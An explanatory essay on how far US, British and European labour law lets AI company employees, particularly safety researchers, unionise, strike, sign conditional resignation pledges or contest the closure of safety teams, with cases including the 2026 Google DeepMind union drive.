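The Act excludes supervisors, who are people with authority to take any of twelve actions towards other employees, including hiring, dismissing, promoting, disciplining and assigning them, or to recommend such actions effectively. This authority must require independent judgement. Under a 2006 decision of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, someone who spends as little as 10% to 15% of their time on such duties can be a supervisor.

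Leading a research project does not automatically make someone a supervisor, and anyone who wants to exclude that person as a supervisor has to prove it. A head of safety would almost certainly count as a supervisor. OpenAI's head of safety signed the July 2026 petition on pacing AI development, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI endorsed the petition, but if it had objected, the Act would probably not have protected the head of safety for signing.

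Courts also exclude managers, meaning people who make company policy or effectively control it. In 1980 the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to the full-time professors at Yeshiva University in New York, because they largely decided what the university taught, how it graded and whom it admitted. The university therefore did not have to bargain with their union.

Safety researchers who only advise on releases can probably unionise. If they win real control over releases, the company could argue that they have become managers and lost the right to a union. Boeing's certification engineers approve designs and still belong to SPEEA, so the power to sign something off does not by itself remove that right. But those engineers apply the government's rules, whereas a safety team that wrote its company's own release policy would look more like the Yeshiva professors.

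Most alignment researchers would count as professional employees. The NLRB cannot put professionals in a bargaining unit with other staff unless a majority of the professionals vote for it. A union could instead ask for a unit containing only the safety team. The NLRB has changed its rule on such small units three times since 2011, most recently in 2022 in favour of unions. A team relying on the current rule would therefore risk another change.

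### What the company must negotiate

Once a union is recognized, the employer must bargain with it in good faith over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment", but does not have to agree to its proposals. Those terms include shares, severance pay, discipline and workload. Either side may raise other subjects, such as a release date or the size of a research budget, but the other may refuse to discuss them, and a union may not hold up the contract over them.

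Two Supreme Court decisions show how the law treats the loss of a whole team. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer dismissed its maintenance workers and hired a contractor to do the same work in the same plant. It wanted to cut labour costs, which the workers' union could have offered to reduce. The Court ruled that the company should have bargained with the union over the decision, and upheld an order to restore the jobs with back pay.

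In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer need not bargain with a union over a decision to close part of its business for purely economic reasons. The employer must bargain only over the effects on workers, and early enough for the talks to be meaningful. The case involved a company that cleaned a nursing home. After a dispute with the home over the cleaning fee, the company ended the contract and dismissed 35 workers who had recently voted for a union. The Court reasoned that a union could do little about the fee, and that employers sometimes need speed and secrecy.

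If an AI company dissolves a unionised alignment team and hires contractors to run the same tests, the case resembles *Fibreboard*. If the company instead gives up the research altogether, the case resembles *First National Maintenance*, and the union can bargain over severance but not over the closure.

The most common case at OpenAI, where researchers move to other teams and the company says their work continues, falls between the two. The company would call this a change of direction, which management can usually decide alone. The union could cite the company's own statement to argue that the same work was continuing and only the managers had changed. The union might win, but I would not expect a quick ruling.

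Under a 1965 Supreme Court decision, a company may not close one part of its business to frighten workers elsewhere out of joining a union. A safety team that was the first group to organise could use this rule if the company closed it and the team could prove that motive.

| Management's action | Must it bargain with the union first? |
|---|---|
| Dismisses a researcher | Over the rules for dismissal; each case then depends on the contract |
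| Gives the team's work to contractors | Probably |
| Ends the work altogether | Only over the effects |
| Cuts its computing power | Probably not |
| Removes its right to sign off on releases | Perhaps, if this changes people's jobs |
| Overrules its findings | No |

A skilled negotiator could widen this list a little by treating testing time as a workload issue, as the New York nurses did with staffing. If a company voluntarily agreed to a clause on testing or computing power, an arbitrator could enforce it while the contract lasted. But the union would have to make concessions on something else to get that clause, and the company could drop it from the next contract.

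### When the danger is to other people

The Act protects employees who act for their "mutual aid or protection", but it may not protect those who act for other people's benefit. The leading case arose at Waters of Orchard Park, a nursing home in New York State that had no air conditioning. Four residents went to hospital with dehydration during a July heat wave (Boggs, *Orchard Park Health Care Center*). Some of the nursing staff talked about the heat, and two of them decided to call a state hotline for complaints about patient care.

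The home suspended both workers, a practical nurse named Carol Gunnersen and a nursing assistant named Kathleen Reed, and later dismissed Reed (Ladwig, 2003). Ladwig, an administrative law judge, found in *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc*, the first decision in the case, that the Act protected the call.

The full NLRB disagreed in *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc* (2004). The two women had worked in the same heat as the residents, and there was no bottled water for staff. But the Board held that they had called the hotline out of concern for the residents, and that the residents' welfare was not one of the women's own working conditions. They would probably have won if they had also complained about the heat they were working in.

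Later cases have followed that line. In a 2007 case, school bus drivers had written to a local school committee about a company bidding for the bus contract. The Board protected drivers who had written about their pay and conditions, but not those who had raised only general worries, including the children's safety. The Board does not appear to have overruled *Waters*.

AI safety researchers are in a worse position than the nurses because the people they worry about are usually outside the workplace. A joint letter warning that a model could help someone make a biological weapon concerns the public, not the researchers' working conditions. A lawyer would therefore advise them to include that warning in a letter about working conditions, such as one saying that testers had four days for a three-week job and feared that managers would blame them for anything they missed. This may well work,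 but it is an odd way to run a warning system, since the researchers' protection would depend on how well they complained about their own jobs.

A second difficulty arises when employees criticise what their employer sells. In 1949 technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, were in dispute with its owner, Jefferson Standard, over how far an arbitrator could review dismissals. They picketed the station, then handed out thousands of leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The company fired ten technicians, and in 1953 the Supreme Court held that it could lawfully dismiss people for such a disloyal attack on its product.

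*Jefferson Standard* is still binding, and only the Supreme Court or Congress could change it. The NLRB normally protects public criticism that mentions a labour dispute and is not too disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue. Courts disagree about how much disloyalty forfeits that protection. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld protection for satellite television installers who told a news programme that their company wanted them to mislead customers. A year later another appeals court ruled against Minneapolis sandwich-shop workers who had campaigned for paid sick leave with posters suggesting that customers might be eating food made by someone ill.

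An AI company's product is the model, so publicly calling the model unsafe is close to what the technicians did in Charlotte. Researchers would be safer if they named the dispute with their employer in the statement, stuck to facts they could prove and left out confidential material. California law and some federal laws separately protect certain whistleblowers, subject to their own conditions.

### Strikes, walkouts and slowdowns

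American employees may strike, and their employer may not dismiss them for it, but it may hire permanent replacements. The rule on replacements comes from *Mackay Radio* (1938), a case about telegraph operators in San Francisco. The company lost because it had refused to take back five of the most active union members. But the Supreme Court also said in passing that an employer may keep the people it hires during a strike, and that remark has shaped American strikes ever since.

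A replaced striker legally remains an employee and goes on a list for the next suitable vacancy. If the strike is over an employer's unfair labour practice, such as punishing union members, the strikers can get their jobs back when they offer to return. A safety team striking over testing time would not have that guarantee.

Some tactics lose legal protection. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely describes a plan by Google DeepMind staff in Britain for "research strikes", in which they would hold back work likely to improve Google's main AI products and hide this by continuing with minor updates. *Unions for AI safety?* similarly suggests slowdowns coordinated across several AI companies. In the United States, the NLRB and the courts generally treat slowdowns and partial strikes as unprotected, because employees may not draw full pay while choosing which of their duties to perform.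 An American researcher could therefore lawfully be fired for joining a research strike, while a full walkout is legally safer and more visible.

Even a full walkout can lose legal protection if stopping work suddenly is dangerous. In *Bethany Medical Center*, a case about hospital staff, the NLRB repeated its rule that employees must take reasonable precautions to protect the employer's plant, equipment and products from foreseeable, imminent danger. The Board applies the same standard to hospitals as to other workplaces, although it considers the risk to patients. People monitoring an AI model during a security incident could therefore lose protection if they left without warning. They would do better to announce when they will leave and hand over to someone else.

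### The labour board in 2026

These rights depend on the NLRB, because employees cannot normally take a claim under the Act straight to court. They must file a charge with one of the agency's offices within six months. If the agency's general counsel takes up the case, it goes to an administrative judge and then to the Board. Either side can then appeal to a federal appeals court. The Board can order reinstatement and back pay but cannot fine the employer.

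Wiessner (2026) reports in *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control* that President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, a Democrat, from the National Labor Relations Board in 2025, leaving it with fewer than the three members it needs to decide cases. Hundreds of cases then stalled for nearly a year. Few fired AI researchers would wait that long to learn whether they could have their jobs back.

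In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican to the five-member Board and gave its only Democrat a second term. Republicans now have the three votes that the Board, by tradition, requires to overrule a precedent. In September the new majority overruled one for the first time. It ended a set of tests that had given employees some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. A researcher who loses their temper in a meeting about a rushed launch now has less protection than a year ago.

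How much less is not entirely clear. Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions* notes that the Board relied on procedural findings, which leave its view of the issue uncertain and may expose other precedents to challenge. With its current members, the Board is very unlikely to overrule *Waters* and protect warnings about danger to the public. It could also make it harder to form a bargaining unit as small as a safety team.

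The agency also may not survive in its present form. Amazon, SpaceX and other companies have sued, arguing that its internal hearings violate the Constitution. Wiessner reports that the Board has also given up a case involving SpaceX to another federal labour agency. SpaceX now includes xAI, which develops the Grok models. If SpaceX as a whole fell outside the Act, xAI's researchers might have to organise under other rules, though the case was not about them.

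AI staff can still organise. A company can recognise a union voluntarily, and is more likely to do so if it badly needs the employees who are asking.

### Power from being hard to replace

AI researchers have influenced their employers mainly because they were hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers United*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, explains this by supply and demand. A software company can choose from thousands of people for most jobs, but an AI specialist once told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a leading model. That number has grown, though training a researcher still takes years.

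The essay also proposes that staff press for an elected seat on the board and something like a works council. Such a council could break US law, because the Act forbids employers to dominate or fund an employee body that deals with them over working conditions. The rule is meant to stop companies from setting up unions they control. In 1992 the NLRB applied it to committees that an Indiana manufacturer had created to discuss matters such as pay and absence. An AI company could probably set up an elected committee that dealt only with model safety. If the committee started to negotiate over the testers' hours or a colleague's dismissal, it could become illegal unless the employees ran it independently.

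Informal pressure has had some success. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages and credits the staff for the reversal. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep the best researchers.

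These wins concerned political donations and support for bills, which are small concessions for a company compared with delaying a launch. Curi also describes executives adapting to a public backlash and a run of safety incidents, so the company had other reasons to move in the direction staff wanted. The same week, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Safety researchers are scarce, but that did not protect these three, perhaps because their work did not bring in revenue.

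A single employee can sometimes get attention by leaving. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon announced in September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. It adds that chief executives' calls for a slowdown increased that attention further. But Coxon could only resign once, and he no longer has any say over what Anthropic does.

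In an online discussion, *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, participants instead considered refusing work that makes models more powerful and waiting for the company to act. Some thought being fired would make a better story than resigning. One replied that a sensible company would not fire the researcher, but would leave them in a job with less influence or happily have them do safety work. If the company did fire the researcher, the Act would probably not help, because a lone refusal is not concerted activity.

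Garrison Lovely argued in May 2026 that this kind of power was close to its peak. He reasoned that researchers are powerful because companies cannot train better models without them. But the companies are trying to build AI that can do AI research, and if they succeed, they will be able to buy computer chips instead of employing their most expensive staff. Researchers would lose their leverage first, and everyone else would lose it later. Lovely thought full automation would take longer than the year some people were predicting, but he urged staff to use their power while they had it.

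Lovely's own examples suggest that protest at Google had already become less effective. Google let a Pentagon contract called Project Maven lapse in 2019 after employees objected. In 2024 it fired 50 people who had protested a contract with Israel. In 2026 more than 600 employees asked its chief executive to keep Google's AI out of classified military work, and the company signed a deal for such work anyway.

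The wider technology industry followed the same course. In *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (2026), the tech labour writer JS Tan tells Blanc that employers stopped courting their staff in about 2022, when interest rates rose and executives tired of internal dissent. Tan says they used layoffs to get rid of particular groups, including AI ethics teams and content moderators. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) names AI as a major cause of the more recent decline in workers' leverage.

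Brookings predicts the opposite for AI specialists, whose power it expects to grow along with the technology. Both predictions could come true for different people. If a few researchers direct large numbers of AI agents, losing one of them might hurt a company more than it does now, while losing an ordinary tester would barely affect it. A union would then have many members but little power, and the few researchers with power would need it least.

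### Would a union or a pledge work better?

By the autumn of 2026, people who worry about AI risk were debating whether safety staff should organise, although many are sceptical of unions in general. Scott Alexander, a widely read essayist, made a case for organising. The sceptics' main objections were legal: business strategy lies outside the duty to bargain, team leaders may count as supervisors, and a company can replace strikers. Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer who has worked at the NLRB, was more optimistic and persuaded at least one sceptic that a union was possible.

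The optimists have a good point that a contract could be useful even if it never mentioned model releases. Shares are part of pay, so a union could bargain for more cash in place of shares, or for shares that keep vesting during a strike. It could also ask the company to dismiss people only for just cause, give longer notice, and help with visas. A strike fund could cover lost wages. Each of these would make it less risky for a researcher to disagree with management, whatever the disagreement was about.

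A union needs a majority, and the people most worried about safety may not have one. They could instead sign a conditional resignation pledge, an agreement to leave together if the company does some specified thing. The pledge is meant to help researchers who would otherwise have to act alone. A researcher might join a company because of its safety promises and privately decide to quit if it breaks them. When it does, the researcher stays because quitting alone would change nothing, which makes a later threat to leave less convincing.

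A pledge could work as follows:

1. The organisers write down a red line, meaning the event that triggers the resignations.
2. Employees sign in confidence with an outside body, such as a law firm.
3. The outside body tells the employer how many have signed, but not who.
4. The pledge takes effect only if enough people sign, so nobody has to act as part of a tiny group.
5. If the employer seems to have crossed the line, the outside body decides whether it has.
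6. If so, the signatories resign.

Confidentiality matters because the Act may not protect the staff involved. A red line about public safety raises the same problem as the call in *Waters*, and a company that knew the names could dismiss the organisers first. Someone who resigns also gives up the job, unlike a striker.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are made up. A company has 500 researchers, of whom 100 have signed a pledge. Each signatory would lose $3 million in unvested shares by leaving. Replacing one would cost the company $5 million in recruitment and lost work, on top of ordinary pay. The red line is a release before the company has finished its own safety tests, and the company would gain $300 million by crossing it.

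If all 100 left, the company would lose $500 million, which is more than the $300 million gain, so a company that believed they would leave would finish the tests. Only 60 departures would wipe out the gain.

The company may not believe them, though, because each signatory has 3 million reasons to find an excuse. If managers expect half of them to stay, the expected loss is 50 × $5 million, or $250 million, and the release goes ahead. In general, the threat works if

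signatories × share expected to leave × replacement cost > gain from crossing the line.

If managers expected half the signatories to leave, the pledge would need more than 120 of them. Staff could recruit more people or make leaving cheaper. Suppose a fund promised to make up half of each person's lost shares, and managers then expected 75 of the original 100 to go. The company's expected loss would rise to $375 million and the threat would work. The fund would need $150 million to cover all 100 people, but it would spend nothing if the company backed down.

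Thirty alignment researchers could not do this alone. If they all left, the company would lose only $150 million, and probably less if it saw their work as an obstacle. The pledge would need signatures from people who train the models.

The calculation leaves out two things that help the signatories. Replacing 50 people at once is probably more than 50 times as hard as replacing one, and the resignations would make headlines. But managers might also accept a loss this time to discourage future pledges.

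This kind of threat brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI. Nearly all the staff had joined it, so the directors could not safely assume it was a bluff. The staff also had one clear demand and jobs available elsewhere. A safety pledge would have none of these advantages.

### Vague lines, visas and automation

A red line such as "the company starts racing to build AGI" is almost useless, because managers would deny it and signatories would disagree among themselves. A much better one is "the company releases a model without publishing the test results its safety policy requires." But the company could evade that by rewriting the policy, or by giving the model to selected customers and not calling it a release. More exact wording makes it easier for management to do something just as dangerous that the wording does not cover.

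Researchers also disagree about how dangerous AI is, so a line that hundreds of them would sign is likely to describe something plainly terrible, and resigning after the company crossed it might be too late to help. The outside body could judge unclear cases, but that works only if the signatories trust it. I think the best lines are procedural commitments the company has already made, such as a promise to give named outside testers access before a launch. A breach would be easy to establish and would happen before any harm.

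Visas are a more immediate obstacle for many staff. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Nonprofit research organisations could help, since many are exempt from the annual limit on new H-1B visas. But they would have to provide real jobs, and few could hire dozens of highly paid researchers in the same month. A pledge could excuse visa holders from resigning, but the employer would then expect fewer resignations than signatures.

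Even a well-written pledge could stop working as AI does more of the research, because the company loses less when a researcher leaves. In the table, the invented $300 million gain stays the same and only the replacement cost changes.

| Cost of replacing one researcher | Break-even number of signatories if all would leave | If half would leave |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 60 | 120 |
| $2 million | 150 | 300 |
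| $500,000 | 600 | 1,200 |

At $500,000, the company would still gain by crossing the line even if all 500 researchers sincerely signed the pledge. Long before the cost fell that far, managers who believed it was about to fall could postpone the confrontation until the pledge was harmless. A contract clause or a law does not weaken in the same way when the people it protects become easier to replace. Staff who want either would do better to press for it while the company still needs them.

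## What can staff in Britain and the European Union demand of an AI company?

Employees of Google DeepMind in London are trying to win a union contract while the company still needs them. They would have the first recognised union at a company that builds leading AI models. British law can force Google to bargain with them, but only over pay, hours and holidays, and they mainly want a say in how armies use their work. Employees in Germany, France and the Netherlands can elect works councils with wider rights, though these mostly concern jobs in the council's own country.

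### The Google DeepMind union drive

After staff protests over Project Maven in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the promise from its website in February 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, dates the start of the union drive at Google DeepMind to that change.

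Unions had already tried to organise Google's wider British workforce. Unite the Union's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* gives the 2023 layoffs and repeated reorganisations as the reasons for its earlier campaign with the Communication Workers Union (CWU). The two unions took a claim against Google UK to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that rules on union recognition. The CAC closed the case in November 2025 (*CAC Outcome*, 2025). The claim evidently did not lead to a recognised union, because Google said six months later that it had none in Britain.

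In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", despite a protest letter from more than 600 employees. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* is a researcher's account of spending months trying to prevent such a deal. The researcher asked senior people known for their concern about AI ethics and safety to act, and nearly all declined.

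The union members took a collective route. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that 98% of CWU members at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition. That is a vote of people who had already joined, and nobody had yet asked the rest of the staff. In early May the CWU and Unite wrote to management on behalf of at least 1,000 people connected with the London office. Their demands were:

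- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries
- the return of the promise on weapons and surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds

The letter gave Google ten working days to recognise the unions or agree to mediated talks, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google refused on 19 May. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying it had declined a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". Google offered to meet the unions through Acas, a public conciliation service. The Communication Workers Union welcomed the offer and expected a formal ballot within months, according to its *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

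Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that the offer gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend, before the unions could ask the CAC to step in. The unions did not apply until 12 November. John Chadfield, the CWU's officer for technology workers, complained that management had left the talks to its personnel staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides of the question.

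Google has not conceded anything on the contracts themselves. A spokeswoman said in April that the company was proud to support national security, and that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. At the start of December the organisers expected a vote soon (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*), but the CAC had not announced a date.

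None of the four demands covers the budget or independence of a safety team. The demand for an ethics body comes closest, because researchers could take findings there that their managers had rejected. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff could regain influence through a seat in the company's ethics or deployment reviews, or on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Such a seat would bring employees much closer to decisions about releasing models than anything a British union can compel.

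### Why compulsory bargaining stops at pay, hours and holidays

A British employer may voluntarily recognise a union and bargain with it about anything. Since 2000, a union that cannot get such an agreement has been able to ask the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) to impose recognition. Parliament designed this as a fallback and limited the bargaining to pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree otherwise. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* lists the same three subjects.

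According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's legal argument is that staff can negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. This correctly describes what the unions can compel. If the two sides can't agree on how to bargain, the CAC can impose a procedure that a court will enforce. Managers must then attend meetings and answer pay claims, but they don't have to accept any claim, and they can refuse to discuss a military contract or a release date.

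A safety team could still benefit from bargaining over the three subjects. Hours include overtime, so a union could ask for limits on how long model testers work in the weeks before a launch. Recognition also gives the union rights under British law that it does not have to bargain for. The employer must disclose information the union needs for pay talks. The union can appoint safety representatives with powers of inspection. If the company plans 20 or more redundancies at one site within 90 days, it must consult the union about ways to avoid them. An employer that fails to consult can owe each person up to 180 days' pay.

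That last right would matter if Google closed a large safety team in London. It would not apply to a team of fifteen unless the company was cutting other jobs at the same time.

British strike law may make the demand for a right to refuse projects more useful than it looks. A lawful strike needs a ballot, notice to the employer, and a dispute mainly about matters such as contract terms, dismissals or the allocation of work. A strike only to end a military contract would probably fail the last test. In 1977 the Court of Appeal stopped a union from blocking the BBC's broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa, then under apartheid. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested the outcome could have been different if the union had asked for a contract term letting its members refuse such broadcasts.

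DeepMind's staff are asking for almost exactly that. The argument could fail, though, because a judge in the House of Lords later warned that a union cannot turn another kind of dispute into an employment dispute just by demanding a new contract clause. If it succeeded, researchers could use the same approach for safety, for instance by seeking a right to refuse to work on a model that had not completed its tests.

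The research strikes that DeepMind staff have considered also have stronger legal protection in Britain than in the United States. British law can protect action short of a full strike, although the employer may withhold pay from people who do only part of their job. But the union has to ballot its members and tell the employer in advance, so a research strike that staff concealed behind minor updates would not be protected.

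### What the Employment Rights Act changed

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made it easier for unions to win recognition. Under the old rules, a union applying to the CAC needed at least 10% of the proposed bargaining unit as members. It also had to show that a majority of the unit would probably support it, which is why Unite's petition asked Google staff for majority backing. The Act removed the majority requirement and lets ministers lower the 10% threshold.

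The Act also removed the requirement that a union win the support of at least 40% of everyone in the unit, so a majority of the votes is now enough. Steinhorn puts the DeepMind unit at 1,200 people, which means the old rule would have required at least 480 votes in favour. If 600 people voted and 320 of them supported the union, it would now win with the support of 27% of the unit, 160 votes short of the old threshold.

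The organisers hope that more than half the office will vote. They have good reason to want more than a narrow win, since managers will know the figures and a union that only a quarter of the staff had voted for would have trouble threatening a strike. A defeat would be worse, because it would bar the unions from applying again for much the same group for three years, during which AI companies could automate a good deal of research.

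The Act's right of access came into force on 30 October 2026. Unions can now ask to enter a workplace, or contact its staff online, to recruit and represent them, but not to organise a strike. Employers that keep refusing face fines of up to £500,000. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that within days Google had agreed to admit Prospect, a union for professional and technical staff. Google has more than 7,000 employees in Britain. Prospect had reached a similar agreement with Meta in September.

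Prospect, which is not part of the union drive at DeepMind, wants recognition from Google so that it can negotiate over pay, flexible working and how the company introduces AI. The access agreement may help it reach safety staff outside DeepMind, and there are now more of them.

### Would the DeepMind union cover safety researchers?

The proposed bargaining unit probably includes at least some safety researchers, but only the application itself or the CAC's ruling would settle it. Bot Mutiny describes the unit as roughly 1,000 people in "product-focused roles". Read literally, that could leave out the AGI safety and alignment group, whose members do research and don't build products. But in May the unions spoke of at least 1,000 staff connected with the London office, and Steinhorn writes of a 1,200-person office. If the unions had since dropped the researchers, the total should have fallen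 noticeably.

If Google objects to the unions' proposal, the CAC decides which unit is appropriate. The unit must be compatible with effective management, and the CAC also considers whether a small separate unit would fragment bargaining. This makes a unit for safety researchers alone much less likely than in the United States. But British law has no general exclusion for supervisors, so a head of safety could belong to the unit if its definition covered the post.

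Arguments over these boundaries take time. The CWU's technology branch, which represents the DeepMind members, is also seeking recognition for the British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) reports that the two sides could not agree whether to include managers. The CAC set a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November. A similar dispute at Google would delay the ballot by some weeks.

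In early September Google moved a team of about 90 people who work on responsible AI from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports fears inside the company that the move would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Any of the 90 who work in London may now fall outside a unit defined as DeepMind staff.

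Google moved the team as part of a wider reorganisation, while the two sides were supposed to be discussing recognition. Nothing suggests that it did so to keep the team out of a union. Even if Google had already recognised the CWU and Unite, it would not have had to bargain over the transfer, because the transfer changed nobody's pay, hours or holidays.

British employees have a little-used alternative that might have covered it. In a company with at least 50 employees, 2% of the staff (and at least 15 people) can require management to negotiate a permanent arrangement for informing and consulting employees. In a company of 1,200, that is 24 people, so a safety team of 30 could start the process on its own. If the talks fail, default rules require the employer to consult elected representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised.

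The drawbacks are that management only has to consult, and that the maximum penalty is £75,000. If the company already has an approved consultation agreement, it can usually put the request to a vote of all staff, which a team of thirty would probably lose. Google told Stan that it already works with "internal employee representative groups", so it might well call such a vote.

### The lifelong ban on criticism

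Two DeepMind researchers resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work, and their British colleagues began checking their contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Some contracts contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date, which bound staff not to criticise the company.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had helped with the union drive, made the clause public after she resigned. She resigned because she thought Google's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill. The Washington Post then examined a contract and interviewed two current employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. The employees said the clause discouraged people from publicly discussing the dangers of AI. International Business Times'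 *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) summarises the Post's report.

Google answered that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and had dropped it for new hires. Existing contracts stayed the same, and staff did not want to rely on an executive's assurance. Their caution is reasonable, because a company can change its mind about enforcement, and a former employee deciding whether to speak to a journalist has to consider what Google might do in ten years.

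British law already limits such clauses. A contract cannot stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include a warning that someone's health or safety is in danger. But the law sets strict conditions for taking a warning to the press, and it does not protect general criticism. A researcher who told a regulator about a specific failed test would have a good chance of protection, but one who told a newspaper that DeepMind had become careless might have none, and the clause would discourage that kind of remark.

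By 1 December the company was looking for a way to amend the old contracts, according to Steinhorn. Liguori said that no other leading AI company had such a restrictive clause, although OpenAI used the threat of losing shares for the same purpose until 2024. The dispute produced the clearest gain for DeepMind's staff so far, and they achieved it without union recognition, through one resignation and a month of bad publicity. Employees also told Steinhorn that the publicity had made managers more timid about opposing the union.

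### When a company closes a safety team in Germany

A German works council would have a say much earlier than a British union. Suppose a Californian AI company has employed 200 people in Munich for several years and decides to close its safety team there, dismissing all 30 members. The staff have elected a works council. The company would have to go through these stages:

1. **Information.** It must tell the council before it has made a final decision. The 30 jobs are 15% of the staff. For a site of this size, courts usually treat the loss of at least 10% of the jobs, or more than 25, as an operational change that requires negotiation.
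2. **Talks about the closure itself.** The two sides try to agree on whether, when and how the closure will happen. The council might propose keeping ten testers, or waiting until the next model is out. The conciliation committee can mediate but not forbid the closure.
3. **A social plan.** The two sides negotiate compensation. Normally the conciliation committee can impose a plan, but where a company of this size only cuts jobs, the cuts must reach 20% of the staff or 37 people. With 30 dismissals, the company would say it need not pay. The council would reply that closing a whole department is more than a job cut.
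4. **A hearing on each dismissal.** The council has a week to respond to each ordinary dismissal.
5. **Lawsuits.** Each researcher has three weeks to sue. The court checks whether the company had another suitable vacancy and whether it chose fairly among comparable employees, taking account of age, length of service, dependants and disability. It rarely questions the decision to close the team.

A company that skips the second stage can owe each dismissed employee up to a year's pay, and more for some older employees. Some regional courts will also order the company to stop until the talks have finished, but others refuse. The council's bargaining power comes mainly from delay, because the talks can last for months and a company that wants to finish quickly will often pay more. TikTok's moderators in Berlin, for example, got severance but did not keep their jobs.

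Team size matters a great deal here, and safety teams tend to be small. If the Munich team had 12 members instead of 30, its closure would affect only 6% of the staff. The council would have to show in some other way that the team was an important department. If it could not, the first three stages would not apply, and the council would keep only its rights over individual dismissals and transfers.

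None of these stages requires anyone to consider whether the models would remain safe without the team. The council could raise the question in the second stage, and it might have better evidence than a British union, because the law presumes that a council needs an outside expert when it has to assess the use of AI at work. The employer pays for the expert. An AI company's staff usually use its models first, so the expert could examine some of the risks that the safety team had studied. But the expert would be there to advise on the effects on employees, and the company could object to anything wider. The council's consent right over company doctors and safety engineers would not help, because model testers do not have the same status.

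### Elected members keep their jobs, not their teams

A German employer cannot dismiss a works council member with ordinary notice during their term of office or for a year afterwards. Candidates have similar protection until six months after the election result, and so do some of the people who call a first election. These German protections cover the risky early stage of organising, when DeepMind's organisers in London have chosen to stay anonymous.

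The protection has an exception for closures. If the company shuts the member's department, it must move the member to another one, and it can dismiss them only if a move is impossible. A safety researcher on the Munich council would probably end up in a product team with a secure salary. They could keep asking about safety but would no longer be testing models.

In France, an employer needs a labour inspector's permission to dismiss an elected representative, under much the same procedure that protects occupational physicians. British law offers weaker protection. It treats dismissal for union activities as automatically unfair, and a dismissed organiser can apply within seven days for interim relief. If a tribunal thinks the claim is likely to succeed, it can order the employer to keep paying the organiser until the full hearing, but it can't force the employer to let them return to work.

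### France and the Netherlands

French and Dutch law give representatives more influence over the closure itself than German law does.

| Country | What must happen before the company closes the team | If the company ignores this |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Talks with the works council, if the team is large enough | Compensation, and in some regions a court order to wait |
| France | An opinion from the elected staff committee; for ten or more dismissals within 30 days, approval from the labour authorities | Dismissals without the required approval are void |
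| Netherlands | Advice from the works council on an important reorganisation | The council can ask a court to reverse the decision |
| Britain | Consultation, if there are 20 or more redundancies at one site | Up to 180 days' pay for each person |

The French approval rule applies to companies with at least 50 employees. Officials check that the company followed the procedure and offered enough help with redeployment and retraining. They do not judge whether it had a good business reason for closing the team.

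Dutch works councils, which companies with at least 50 employees must have, can come closer to contesting a decision itself. If management rejects the council's advice, it must normally wait a month before acting. During that month the council can go to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist court in Amsterdam, and argue that a reasonable employer could not have made this decision after weighing the interests involved. Judges give management wide discretion and most often intervene when a company has explained its decision badly or left out information. An AI company that closed a safety team without saying who would take over its tests might be vulnerable to such a challenge.

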